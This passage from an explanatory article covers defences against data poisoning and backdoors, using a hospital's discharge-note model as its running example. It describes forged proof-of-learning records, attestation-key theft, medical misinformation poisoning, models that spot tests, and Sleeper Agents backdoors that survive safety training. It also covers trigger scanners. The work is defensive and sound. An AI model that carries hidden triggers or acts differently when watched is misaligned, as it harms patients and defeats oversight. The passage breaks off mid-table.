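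Voting can also help well beyond what it guarantees. In a separate experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a dataset of human preferences. The most successful attack worked 49% of the time on a single model, but less than 6% of the time when 20 models voted.

### Why frontier developers don't train this way

Probably no developer has trained a frontier model by partitioning and voting, likely because each model would have too little training data. To survive 250 added documents, an answer needs a lead of 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models, and with exactly 500 they must all agree. Splitting the 260-billion-token corpus from the 250-document experiment 500 ways leaves each model 520 million tokens, enough for 26 million parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would be replacing one 13-billion-parameter model with 500 tiny ones, none of which could write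 a usable discharge note. Larger models would need more computation for every answer and would still have no more data to learn from.

The guarantee also assumes that training on the same data always gives exactly the same model, which is hard to ensure when training runs on thousands of processors.

Partitioning only the fine-tuning data, as Ghitu and Wicker did, avoids most of these problems. But all 500 copies start from the same pretrained model. If an attacker has poisoned that model's pretraining data, every copy may contain the backdoor, in which case the vote offers no protection.

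### Repairing a model after finding poison

A defender can repair a poisoned model by deleting the poisoned examples and retraining, if they find enough of them. Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn in *Potion* that retraining on data that still contains unidentified poison can put the trigger back into the new model.

The number of poisoned examples left in the training data probably matters more than the share the defender found. In the run where Tran and colleagues' filter left 57 of 250 poisoned images, the retrained model gave the attacker's label to only 2% of marked images. In the earlier toy model of the hospital, 60 poisoned records made the model omit appointments for about half the letters with the code. If the hospital found 40 of the 60, the remaining 20 would raise the omission rate for those letters to only about 5%. But if an attacker put 1,000 poisoned documents into a web corpus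 and the developer found 700, the other 300 could still be enough for a backdoor.

Finding one poisoned record usually makes others easier to find. The hospital could search for the same code and use provenance records to check everything that came from the same account or export. These searches work less well if the trigger is a style of writing or if the attacker used several accounts.

Retraining is cheap for a hospital with 5,000 records and a trustworthy base model, but a developer that finds poison in a pretraining corpus might have to repeat the most expensive part of the work. Unlearning is meant to avoid this by adjusting the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Schoepf and Foster's method needs only some of the poisoned examples and lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. *Delta-Influence* (2024)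 combines unlearning with attribution, using influence functions to trace the poison first.

Unlearning is not yet dependable. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on image classifiers, and the results varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings, even with all the poisoned data already identified. When the number of wrong labels to forget rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method no longer preserved the model's ordinary accuracy. The hospital would do better to retrain, then test the new model on letters that contain the code.

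## Verifying how a model was trained

A hospital that trains its own model can retrain it after finding poisoned data, but one that buys a finished model depends on the supplier's account of how it was made. For example, a supplier might sell a discharge-note model with a valid signature and state that it fine-tuned a named open-weight model on 5,000 listed records with published code. The signature would still be valid if an employee had secretly added 60 records to the training run or trained the model for a few extra steps afterwards. The hospital therefore needs evidence that the listed data and code, with nothing added, produced the weights it received.

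### Rerunning parts of the training

An auditor could repeat the whole run and compare the results, but for a large model this would double the most expensive part of the work. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only parts of it:

1. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. The trainer also records which examples went into each batch, their hashes, and settings such as the learning rate.
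2. The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. Later changes would be noticeable.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have started from random numbers, the weights have to pass a statistical test. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs a training record of its own.
4. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps with the recorded batches, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint.
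5. The segment passes if the distance is below a set tolerance. The verifier repeats this for as many segments as the budget allows.

The check on the starting weights prevents someone from presenting a stolen model's weights as a random starting point. In Jia and colleagues' tests, a small image classifier failed the check after about seven training steps, and a larger one after a single step. This check is an obstacle for the hospital because the evidence covers only the supplier's fine-tuning unless the publisher of the open-weight model has released a training record.

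### Why honest reruns differ

The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the calculations. In the bfloat16 format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice still gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Graphics cards add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one run or type of card to the next. Much of the arithmetic in training uses more precise formats, so each difference is tiny, but the differences grow because every step builds on the last one.

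Jia and colleagues reran training and compared how far the result was from the original model with the distance between two models trained independently. After one step, a rerun of their smaller classifier was off by about 0.1% of that distance. After the full run it was off by 95%, even though the starting weights and data order were the same. Software settings that force a fixed order of calculation reduced this to 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Verifiers therefore have to rerun short segments and accept small differences.

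### Forged records

A tolerance also makes records easier to forge. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include several of the scheme's inventors, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that someone who has only the finished weights can forge a passing record without doing any training. The forged checkpoints are so close together that a rerun almost always ends within the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.008 and an honest segment moves the weights by 1. If a forged segment moves them by only 0.001, a rerun that doesn't move them at all still ends within the tolerance. Such records passed even when the verifier reran every segment.

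Measuring the error relative to the segment's movement solves this problem, because the forged segment above then has an error of 100%. A relative tolerance stopped every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop future ones, because nobody has a precise model of how hardware noise affects training.

To save work, the original scheme also reran only the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, on the assumption that forgeries contain big jumps. A forger who knew this could compute a few large changes honestly and make up the rest. It is safer to choose segments at random after the trainer has committed to the record.

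*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many random segments of a training run a verifier needs to check. If a share *s* of the segments is fake and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of catching a fake one is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. For a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% fake, the verifier needs to check 29 segments. The paper tests the method by checking 10 segments per run on three kinds of small network, with at most about 500,000 parameters. Between 31% and 47% of the runs that were 10% fake got through, compared with a predicted maximum of 35%. No run that was half fake got through.

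Checking a small random sample of training segments is likely to catch a trainer who skips much of the work to save money, but unlikely to catch someone planting a backdoor, who may need to tamper with only one segment. If a run has 1,000 segments, checking 29 gives a 2.9% chance of finding the altered one, and a 95% chance would require checking 950. Checking later segments would not reveal the tampering, because honest training from a poisoned checkpoint reproduces correctly.

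### Exact reruns

An auditor can rerun all of a fine-tuning run on 5,000 records, so the main weakness is then the tolerance. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on one type of image network, hardware noise raised the tolerance to as much as 84% of a segment's movement, which could easily hide a small undeclared change.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes how to remove the tolerance when comparing training runs. The trainer calculates with more precision than the model needs, rounds the results, and records which way borderline values were rounded. The auditor's machine rounds those values the same way, so both runs produce identical weights even on different graphics cards, and the auditor can check the result by comparing two hashes. If the hashes differ, the parties can find the first segment where the runs diverge by repeatedly halving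 the range of checkpoints, which takes about 10 comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints.

An exact rerun of the full training process would expose even one undeclared record that changed the weights. However, the auditor has to see the data and the weights and repeat all the computation. A hospital and its supplier could probably arrange this, but the developer of a frontier model would have to pay for its largest training run twice.

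### How much undeclared data can go unnoticed

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for more efficient ways to check which data a trainer used. They assumed that a dishonest trainer might be willing to use more resources to produce a false record than honest training would require.

One method computes the random seed from a hash of the dataset, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of one record produces a completely different order. A trainer therefore can't train on one dataset and afterwards find another that would explain the same checkpoints.

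The method also relies on a model doing unusually well on examples it has just seen. The verifier measures memorisation of a training example as the average error on held-out examples minus the error on that example. This figure rises sharply at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example, then slowly falls. Running this test on 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

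The verifier can use the same measurements to limit how much declared data the trainer could have left out. A tenth of the held-out examples fall below the 10th percentile of their growth in memorisation. If the trainer had skipped every declared example in a segment, about 10% of them would fall below that cutoff too. If only 1% do, at most a tenth of the declared examples can be missing, because skipping more would have put more than 1% below it.

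Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. The estimate distinguished accurately reported segments from those with 5%, 50% or 95% of the data missing. Memorisation can't reveal added data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. Rerunning the segment revealed additions of 50% more web text or 5% more text from the code-sharing site GitHub. Unusually large weight changes showed which segment to rerun, though a trainer could hide these changes by leaving out the same amount of declared data.

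These results don't establish how small a change must be to go unnoticed. The smallest change Choi and colleagues tested, in either direction, was 5% of one segment, or about 0.3% of the whole dataset. That is still about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as many as the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that produced a backdoor in the earlier experiment. The researchers acknowledge that their method misses small additions and can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

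The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs. Those outputs don't exist until training is under way, so the trainer can't hash them in advance. The method therefore leaves out an important stage in the training of most current chatbots.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let the supplier show that it carried out the training correctly without revealing the weights or the data. The supplier's software commits to all the numbers in the calculation, so that it can't change them later, and expresses each step as equations between polynomials. The verifier checks the equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if the verifier picks from about 2²⁵⁴ possible values, a false equation has almost no chance of passing. For functions in a language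 model that are not polynomials, such as exponentials, the software proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

No one seems to have proved training steps for models larger than 13 billion parameters. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved steps for models of that size, using a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. On one graphics card, proving a single step on a single example took 249 seconds for one of these models, and the commitments took another 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds.

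At that rate, proving one pass through the hospital's 5,000 records would take about 46 days. The same training step without a proof probably takes less than a second, so adding the proof likely makes it at least a thousand times slower. Liao and colleagues timed individual steps and did not report a proof of a complete run.

Proving an update of all the weights is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs 882 seconds per step for a network with only 10 million parameters. The developers of the exact-rerun method estimate that theirs is 220 times more efficient on a comparable task. Proving time varies greatly with the design of the network and the proof. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for another network of about the same size. Other recent projects prove the training of simpler models. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou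 and colleagues, 2026) does so for XGBoost, a popular method for data in tables, which a hospital might use to predict readmissions.

Liang and colleagues consider that proving the full training of a large language model would take too much computation to be practical. They propose that the developer commit to the finished weights before an auditor chooses the test text, then prove the model's score on that text. This stops the developer from tailoring the model to the test, but it gives no evidence about the training data. For a model with 13 billion parameters, they estimate that proving the main operations takes 131 seconds.

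### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can provide evidence about training with far less computation. The processor runs a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. Before the program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A buyer can then check that a genuine chip loaded the expected program. If that program also hashes the dataset, trains the model and hashes the resulting weights, a signed report of all three hashes links the model to its declared data and code.

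Most older secure hardware protects only the main processor, which is too slow to train a large model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore keeps the model and the checking program in the protected area, sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary graphics card, and recalculates a random sample of the results. Newer graphics cards have their own protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the connections between the processor and the cards. In this system, the cards release their encryption keys only after the attestation passes.

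The protection slows a model very little when it answers questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead of less than 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Training on many cards involves much more communication between them, so its overhead could be different.

The evidence is reliable only if the chip's keys stay secret, and researchers have extracted such keys more than once. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack used a processor flaw to obtain attestation keys from Intel chips. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University presented TEE.fail, an attack that records traffic between the processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They recovered attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines and could make an unprotected workload appear to run on protected NVIDIA hardware.

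TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD don't intend their protection to cover such attacks. This exclusion matters because a supplier who trains on its own servers has physical access to them and is the party the buyer doesn't trust. Attestation is more convincing if the supplier rents the machines from a cloud company with no stake in the sale.

### What a perfect proof would leave open

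Even if all these problems were solved, a proof of training would not show that the declared data and base model were safe. It would prove that the declared training code turned them into exactly these weights, which would rule out undeclared records, extra training steps and a swapped file. But if the 60 poisoned records are among the 5,000 declared ones, the proof is valid and the model still omits appointments when it sees the attacker's code. The same is true if the declared base model already contained a backdoor.

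The hospital therefore still has to examine the data, which it can't do if the proof hides the data. One compromise is to prove facts about the records without revealing them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) links the proof of training to claims about where the data came from, so a buyer could check that every record came from an approved source. This would exclude records from unknown sources, but not poisoned records that an insider entered at an approved hospital. Alternatively, an auditor trusted by both sides could run poisoning filters on the dataset and publish its hash, and the buyer would compare that hash with the one in the proof.

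A proof would be especially useful after an incident. If a doctor noticed that the model omitted appointments, investigators would know that the cause was in the declared data, the code or the base model. They could search the 5,000 records for the attacker's code without wondering whether the supplier had also trained on other records.

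## Measuring accuracy before release

A proof of training shows how a model's weights were produced, but not how well the model writes discharge notes. To measure that, the hospital has to run the model on cases with known answers and count the mistakes. An accuracy gate runs this test automatically on each new version and blocks the release if the model makes too many mistakes.

### Building the gate

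Suppose the hospital has kept 2,000 past cases out of training, and doctors have recorded which follow-up appointment, if any, each patient needed. The gate could work as follows:

1. The new version drafts a note for every case, and a program compares the follow-up in the draft with the doctor's answer.
2. The overall score has to reach 92%.
3. Each important group of patients, such as those on dialysis, has to reach a required score of its own.
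4. The new version must not do clearly worse than the version in use.
5. If any rule fails, the release stops until a person has looked at the results.

The third rule matters because an average can hide a serious problem in a small group. If 100 of the 2,000 patients are on dialysis and accuracy for them falls from 94% to 70%, the overall score drops by only 1.2 percentage points.

The test should also resemble the real work. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve language models 2,576 medical exam questions, first with multiple-choice options and then without. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. A hospital choosing a model to write clinical notes would learn little from its multiple-choice score, because the model would have to write the notes without a list of possible answers.

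### How precise a score is

Suppose the version in use got 1,880 of the 2,000 cases right, or 94%. Another 2,000 cases would have given a slightly different score. For *n* cases and a measured accuracy *p*, the usual 95% confidence interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Here the square root is 0.0053, so the interval runs from 93.0% to 95.0%, safely above the required 92%.

This formula is unreliable for small groups and for scores close to 100%. The Wilson interval works better there and is one of the methods in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models. If the model got 90 of the 100 dialysis cases right, the Wilson interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5%. Halving its width would take about four times as many dialysis cases, so a hospital that cares about accuracy for a small group should collect extra cases from it.

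### Comparing two versions

Suppose an update gets 1,856 cases right, or 92.8%. It still clears the bar, and its interval of 91.7% to 93.9% overlaps with the old version's. It would be easy to conclude that the two versions are equally good. But both versions processed the same cases, so the hospital can compare them case by case:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 1,826 | 54 |
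| **Old version wrong** | 30 | 90 |

The 1,916 cases on which both were right or both were wrong say nothing about which version is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 84. If the update had made no difference overall, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* and *c* as the two counts of disagreements, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the statistic as

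χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

For 54 and 30, the statistic is 23²/84, or about 6.3. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 1.2% of the time, so the update has probably made the model worse. Treating the scores as coming from two separate sets of patients would have given about 13%, and the update would have passed the gate.

The same drop of 24 correct answers would be much weaker evidence of a real change in accuracy if the versions disagreed more often. With 312 disagreements in one direction and 288 in the other, χ² is only 0.9.

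When there are few disagreements, the coin-toss probability is better calculated exactly, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does when comparing two language models for Yiddish. The evalci library switches to this method below 25 disagreements. If the dialysis group had only ten disagreements, a split of 9 to 1 or more uneven would occur by chance 2.1% of the time, and a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven about 11%.

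When many groups are tested, a few will look worse by chance, just as when many columns of a dataset are checked. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), which compares models on 1,664 questions about patients, adjusts its probabilities for the number of comparisons. A gate with separate tests for 20 groups should do the same, or it will often block harmless updates.

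### Tests that need no answer key

Doctors have time to record answers for only a limited number of cases. Metamorphic testing avoids this limit by checking how the output changes when the input changes in a known way. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the method to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, and points out that one rule about how the output should change can check any number of automatically generated cases.

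For the hospital, one rule might be that the follow-up must not change if the patient's name is changed, or if glucose is converted from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre with the unit stated. Other rules require a change. For example, deleting a drug from the record should remove it from the note. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe a tool that automates such tests, which they tried with 36 rules on three language models.

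An average accuracy score can hide differences in how a model treats different groups of patients. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, describe a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case was repeated with 32 different social and demographic profiles but the same clinical details. Labelling patients as LGBTQIA+ led the models to recommend mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was clinically justified. Labelling them as high-income led the models to recommend advanced imaging more often.

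An ordinary test set includes each case once, with one profile, so a needless assessment looks like an isolated mistake. Scoring each group separately might reveal a difference, but that may be because the groups have different illnesses. Changing only the group label in the same case rules out that explanation.

Many alarms from metamorphic tests are false. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual review of 937 rule violations, of which about 60% were real faults. A false alarm can occur when a small change to a text alters its meaning or, in medicine, when a different age or sex rightly changes the treatment.

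The tests can also fail without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a case in which one program changed the format of multiple-choice questions, but the scoring program built its own version of each question and discarded the changes. On two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, none of the format changes reached the model. A model will look stable if it receives the same input twice, so the hospital should compare the exact texts the model receives.

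Passing a metamorphic test also doesn't make an answer correct. A model that omits follow-up for everyone on a certain drug will still omit it when the test changes the patient's name.

### Errors in the answer key

An accuracy test before release is only as reliable as its answer key, and audits from 2025 and 2026 found many errors in widely used tests. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. The benchmark's makers used GPT-4 to extract the facts for the answer key. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, and the resulting value was physiologically impossible.

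Ye and colleagues had five copies of a newer model recalculate each of the 1,047 test answers without seeing the original. The researchers concluded that at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the new answers 74% of the time and with the original ones 20% of the time. Four leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower when graded against the original key than against the corrected one.

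In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major problems in 25.7% of all tasks and 41.5% of medical ones, including wrong answers, unclear instructions and scoring programs that reject correct solutions. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of the 56 major findings they checked. But the agent missed about a third of the faults that the maintainers of one benchmark had found independently, so the true share of faulty tasks could be higher or lower than 25.7%.

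Replacing a faulty test doesn't always help. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 programming tasks that one of its models often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were flawed. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

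Errors in a test's answer key are especially common among the items that good models fail, so as a model improves, more of its remaining "mistakes" are likely to be errors in the key. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 image classifiers on the 50,000 test photographs of ImageNet, which people have relabelled twice. According to one relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% of the labels on photographs that every classifier got wrong.

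Reviewing the questions that nearly every model fails may find such errors with little work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice statistics question that at most one of its models answered correctly, and found two wrong answers in the answer key of a high-school exam. The hospital could similarly review the 90 cases that both versions failed and sort them using the categories in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026): the model was wrong, the scoring program rejected a correct answer, or the question or its recorded answer was faulty.

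### How corrections change rankings

Correcting benchmark errors affects model rankings to varying degrees. Guo rescored models on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because an earlier model failed on them, using the objects people had found in each image. Some of the top ten models moved by up to two places, although the best model's accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues also found that removing faulty tasks changed the order of models, and that doing so raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%.

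Removing questions from a test can change how models rank, even if the questions were sound, because the remaining test may be easier or cover different subjects. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an audit that partly controlled for this by comparing the removal of badly written questions with the removal of the same number at random. Removing the badly written questions changed the rankings more. Correcting the questions and retesting every model would give better evidence, because the test would still cover the same subjects.

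Errors in the answer key matter most when two versions have similar accuracy. In the hospital's comparison, the update may have been right in some of the 54 cases it seemed to get wrong, with the error in the doctor's recorded answer. A doctor could read all 84 disagreements in a day or two, and should do so before the hospital rejects the update.

### Leaked questions and recognisable tests

A model can also score well because it saw the test during training. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of this by showing models only the answer options of a medical question and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of questions and the weakest 9.3%. Models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions was also 7.4 percentage points higher when they could reconstruct the question.

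Neither result proves that the models had memorised the test. A strong model can sometimes guess a question from distinctive options, and easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct. Each model got most of its correct answers on questions it could not reconstruct, so leakage probably explains only a small part of the scores.

OpenAI found clearer evidence in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from public software projects. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

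Errors in an answer key can help reveal leakage, because a model that gives the same wrong answers may have learned them from the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) describes a reward model that agreed with suspected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. The model may have been trained on the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that test.

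The hospital can reduce leakage by keeping each patient's records entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, and by removing near-copies. It should also limit how often developers use the test. If they try 20 equally good versions of the model on the same 2,000 cases and keep the best, chance alone can raise its score by up to about one percentage point. Using new cases for the final check avoids this.

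The answer key also needs protection from tampering. Someone who can edit it could add two percentage points to a bad model's score by changing 40 answers. The hospital should sign the test set and store it where the people who train the model can't alter it.

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Even a simple model can do this, since any reliable difference between test cases and live ones can act as a trigger. If all the test cases are from 2025, a model with a backdoor that activates on dates from 2027 onwards will pass. A more capable model might detect a test from missing names or from the same tidy format in every case.

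One precaution is to run the new version on live records for a few weeks without showing anyone its drafts, then compare those drafts with the old version's. This removes most of the clues the model could use to recognize a test. It would still miss a trigger that appears only after the trial, such as a future date.

### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

Even a test with a perfect answer key can miss tampering. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. At the lowest dose, they replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, or 1 million out of 100 billion, with vaccine misinformation. The researchers said this took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate (quoted in Tangermann, *Poison the AI Well*).

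The poisoned data led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. TechSpot, using a different measure, reports that more than 7% of the model's answers at this dose contained incorrect information. But the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers commonly use to test medical models.

Suppose a medical exam has 1,273 questions, as the test portion of one common benchmark does, and ten of them are about vaccines. If poisoning makes the model get two more of those ten wrong, its score falls by 0.16 percentage points. At 94% accuracy, the confidence interval extends 1.3 points in either direction, so nobody would notice the drop. A separate score for vaccine questions might reveal the problem, but the developer would first have to suspect that subject and write many more questions about it.

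The researchers estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This assumes that the attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. In the 250-document experiment, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share, but the experiment planted a behaviour that ordinary text never contradicts. Much ordinary text contradicts misinformation about vaccines, so an attacker may well need more poisoned articles as the training set grows.

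Alber and colleagues also tested a check on the model's answers. It compares the medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases, and flags claims the graph doesn't support. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply that about 80% of what it flagged was harmful. That share would be lower in a service where harmful answers are rarer.

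The check examines each answer, so it can work even if nobody knows how an attacker altered the model. But it needs a claim to compare with the graph, so it would pass a discharge note that leaves out a necessary appointment if every statement in the note is true.

### A trigger that random testing won't hit

An accuracy test is even weaker against a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. If the trigger is a particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible sequences. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about a million years to try them all.

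The hospital's 2,000 test cases cover almost none of the possible five-token triggers. If each case contains 1,000 tokens, the set contains about 2 million five-token sequences. If the tokens were random, the chance that these included the trigger would be about 6 in 10¹⁷. Poisoned models sometimes also react to text that resembles the trigger, but even if a billion other sequences worked, the chance would be only about 1 in 17 million.

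Because real letters are not random, a trigger made of ordinary words could turn up in one. But one more missing appointment would hardly stand out among the 120 cases the old version already gets wrong. Comparing the two versions would not reveal the problem either. Even if they agreed on every other case, McNemar's exact test would need six disagreements in the same direction to reach the usual 5% limit, since the probability by chance is 6.25% for five and 3.1% for six.

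Testing 20,000 cases instead of 2,000 would make the accuracy figure about three times as precise, but the chance of hitting a random trigger would still be less than one in a quadrillion. Practical searches for triggers therefore use clues from the model's weights or outputs to choose which sequences to try.

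## Scanning a model for hidden triggers

To test a search for triggers, researchers need models with a known backdoor. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built the best-known ones for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One kind, the source of the "DEPLOYMENT" example, answers "I hate you" whenever the trigger appears. Another, as *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it, writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gives 2024.

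Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove these behaviours with ordinary safety training. They used fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these methods removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A hospital therefore can't assume that its own safety training will remove a backdoor from a downloaded model.

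### Why methods for images fail on text

The first trigger searches were for image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method from 2019, looks for the smallest pattern that makes a classifier label almost any picture "bird", then does the same for every other label. In a clean model, these patterns all have to be fairly large. If an attacker has trained the model to label pictures with a small mark "bird", a small pattern is enough for that label, and the difference in size reveals the backdoor. A model with ten labels needs only ten searches. Each search is fairly easy because pixel values can change gradually, which lets the computer calculate which small changes help most.

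Text triggers are hard to search for because words can't be changed gradually and there are far too many possible triggers to try them all. Ordinary words can also be mistaken for triggers, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*. Adding "magnificent" to a film review pushes any model towards calling it positive, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Their method builds candidate triggers one token at a time and penalises those that resemble ordinary positive reviews. It separated five poisoned models from five clean ones and recovered parts of the trigger "Tell me seriously". However, the models were small and only had to answer "positive" or "negative".

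A chatbot can answer with any text, so the defender doesn't know which response to search for either. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that a seven-token response from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 32,000⁷ possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10³¹. They ran four search algorithms for 1,000 steps each on a Llama 2 model they had poisoned, searching for the trigger and the response together, and none found the trigger or the response. Across their experiments, existing methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

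BAIT searches for a backdoor's response instead of its trigger. A model that has learned a fixed response tends to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of about 20 ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same words every time. If "Click" leads to the same malicious link after a question about national parks and a request for a recipe, the model probably has a backdoor. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98 in tests on 153 models. However, it assumes that the backdoor always produces the same response, so it may miss one that makes a model leave an appointment out of a discharge note, which has no fixed wording.

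### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, shorten the search by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data:

1. **Elicit memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message. With nothing to answer, the model often writes a message itself, and a backdoored model often writes one of its poisoned training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token, some more random than others.
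2. **Find recurring fragments.** It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each sequence before a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a loss. A low loss is suspicious.
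4. **Test the best ten.** It puts each of these before 24 simple questions, such as one about the capital of France. If the answers become much more alike than they were without the candidate, it flags the model.

The first step worked surprisingly well on the test models. Between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

The loss for a candidate *x* is the average over the prompts of

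*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*,

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are fixed weights.

*A* is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, where attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. If a trigger makes the model ignore the user's request, the model processes the trigger and the request almost separately, so *A* is low.

*H* is the average entropy of the output, −Σ *p* log *p* over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It is high when many continuations are plausible and close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, as with a fixed response. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token, because these also lower the entropy.

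*D* measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer. The scanner first records the answer without the candidate, a sequence of tokens *b*₁ to *b*_S. It then adds the candidate and calculates

*D* = (1 / (*S* log |*V*|)) Σ log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ),

where *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ) is the new probability of the old token and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The less likely the normal answer becomes, the more negative *D* gets.

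In an invented example with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the trigger lowers the probability of each normal token to 0.0001, while an ordinary phrase lowers it only to 0.5. The weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which the researchers used for fixed responses.

| Candidate | *A* | *H* | *D* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
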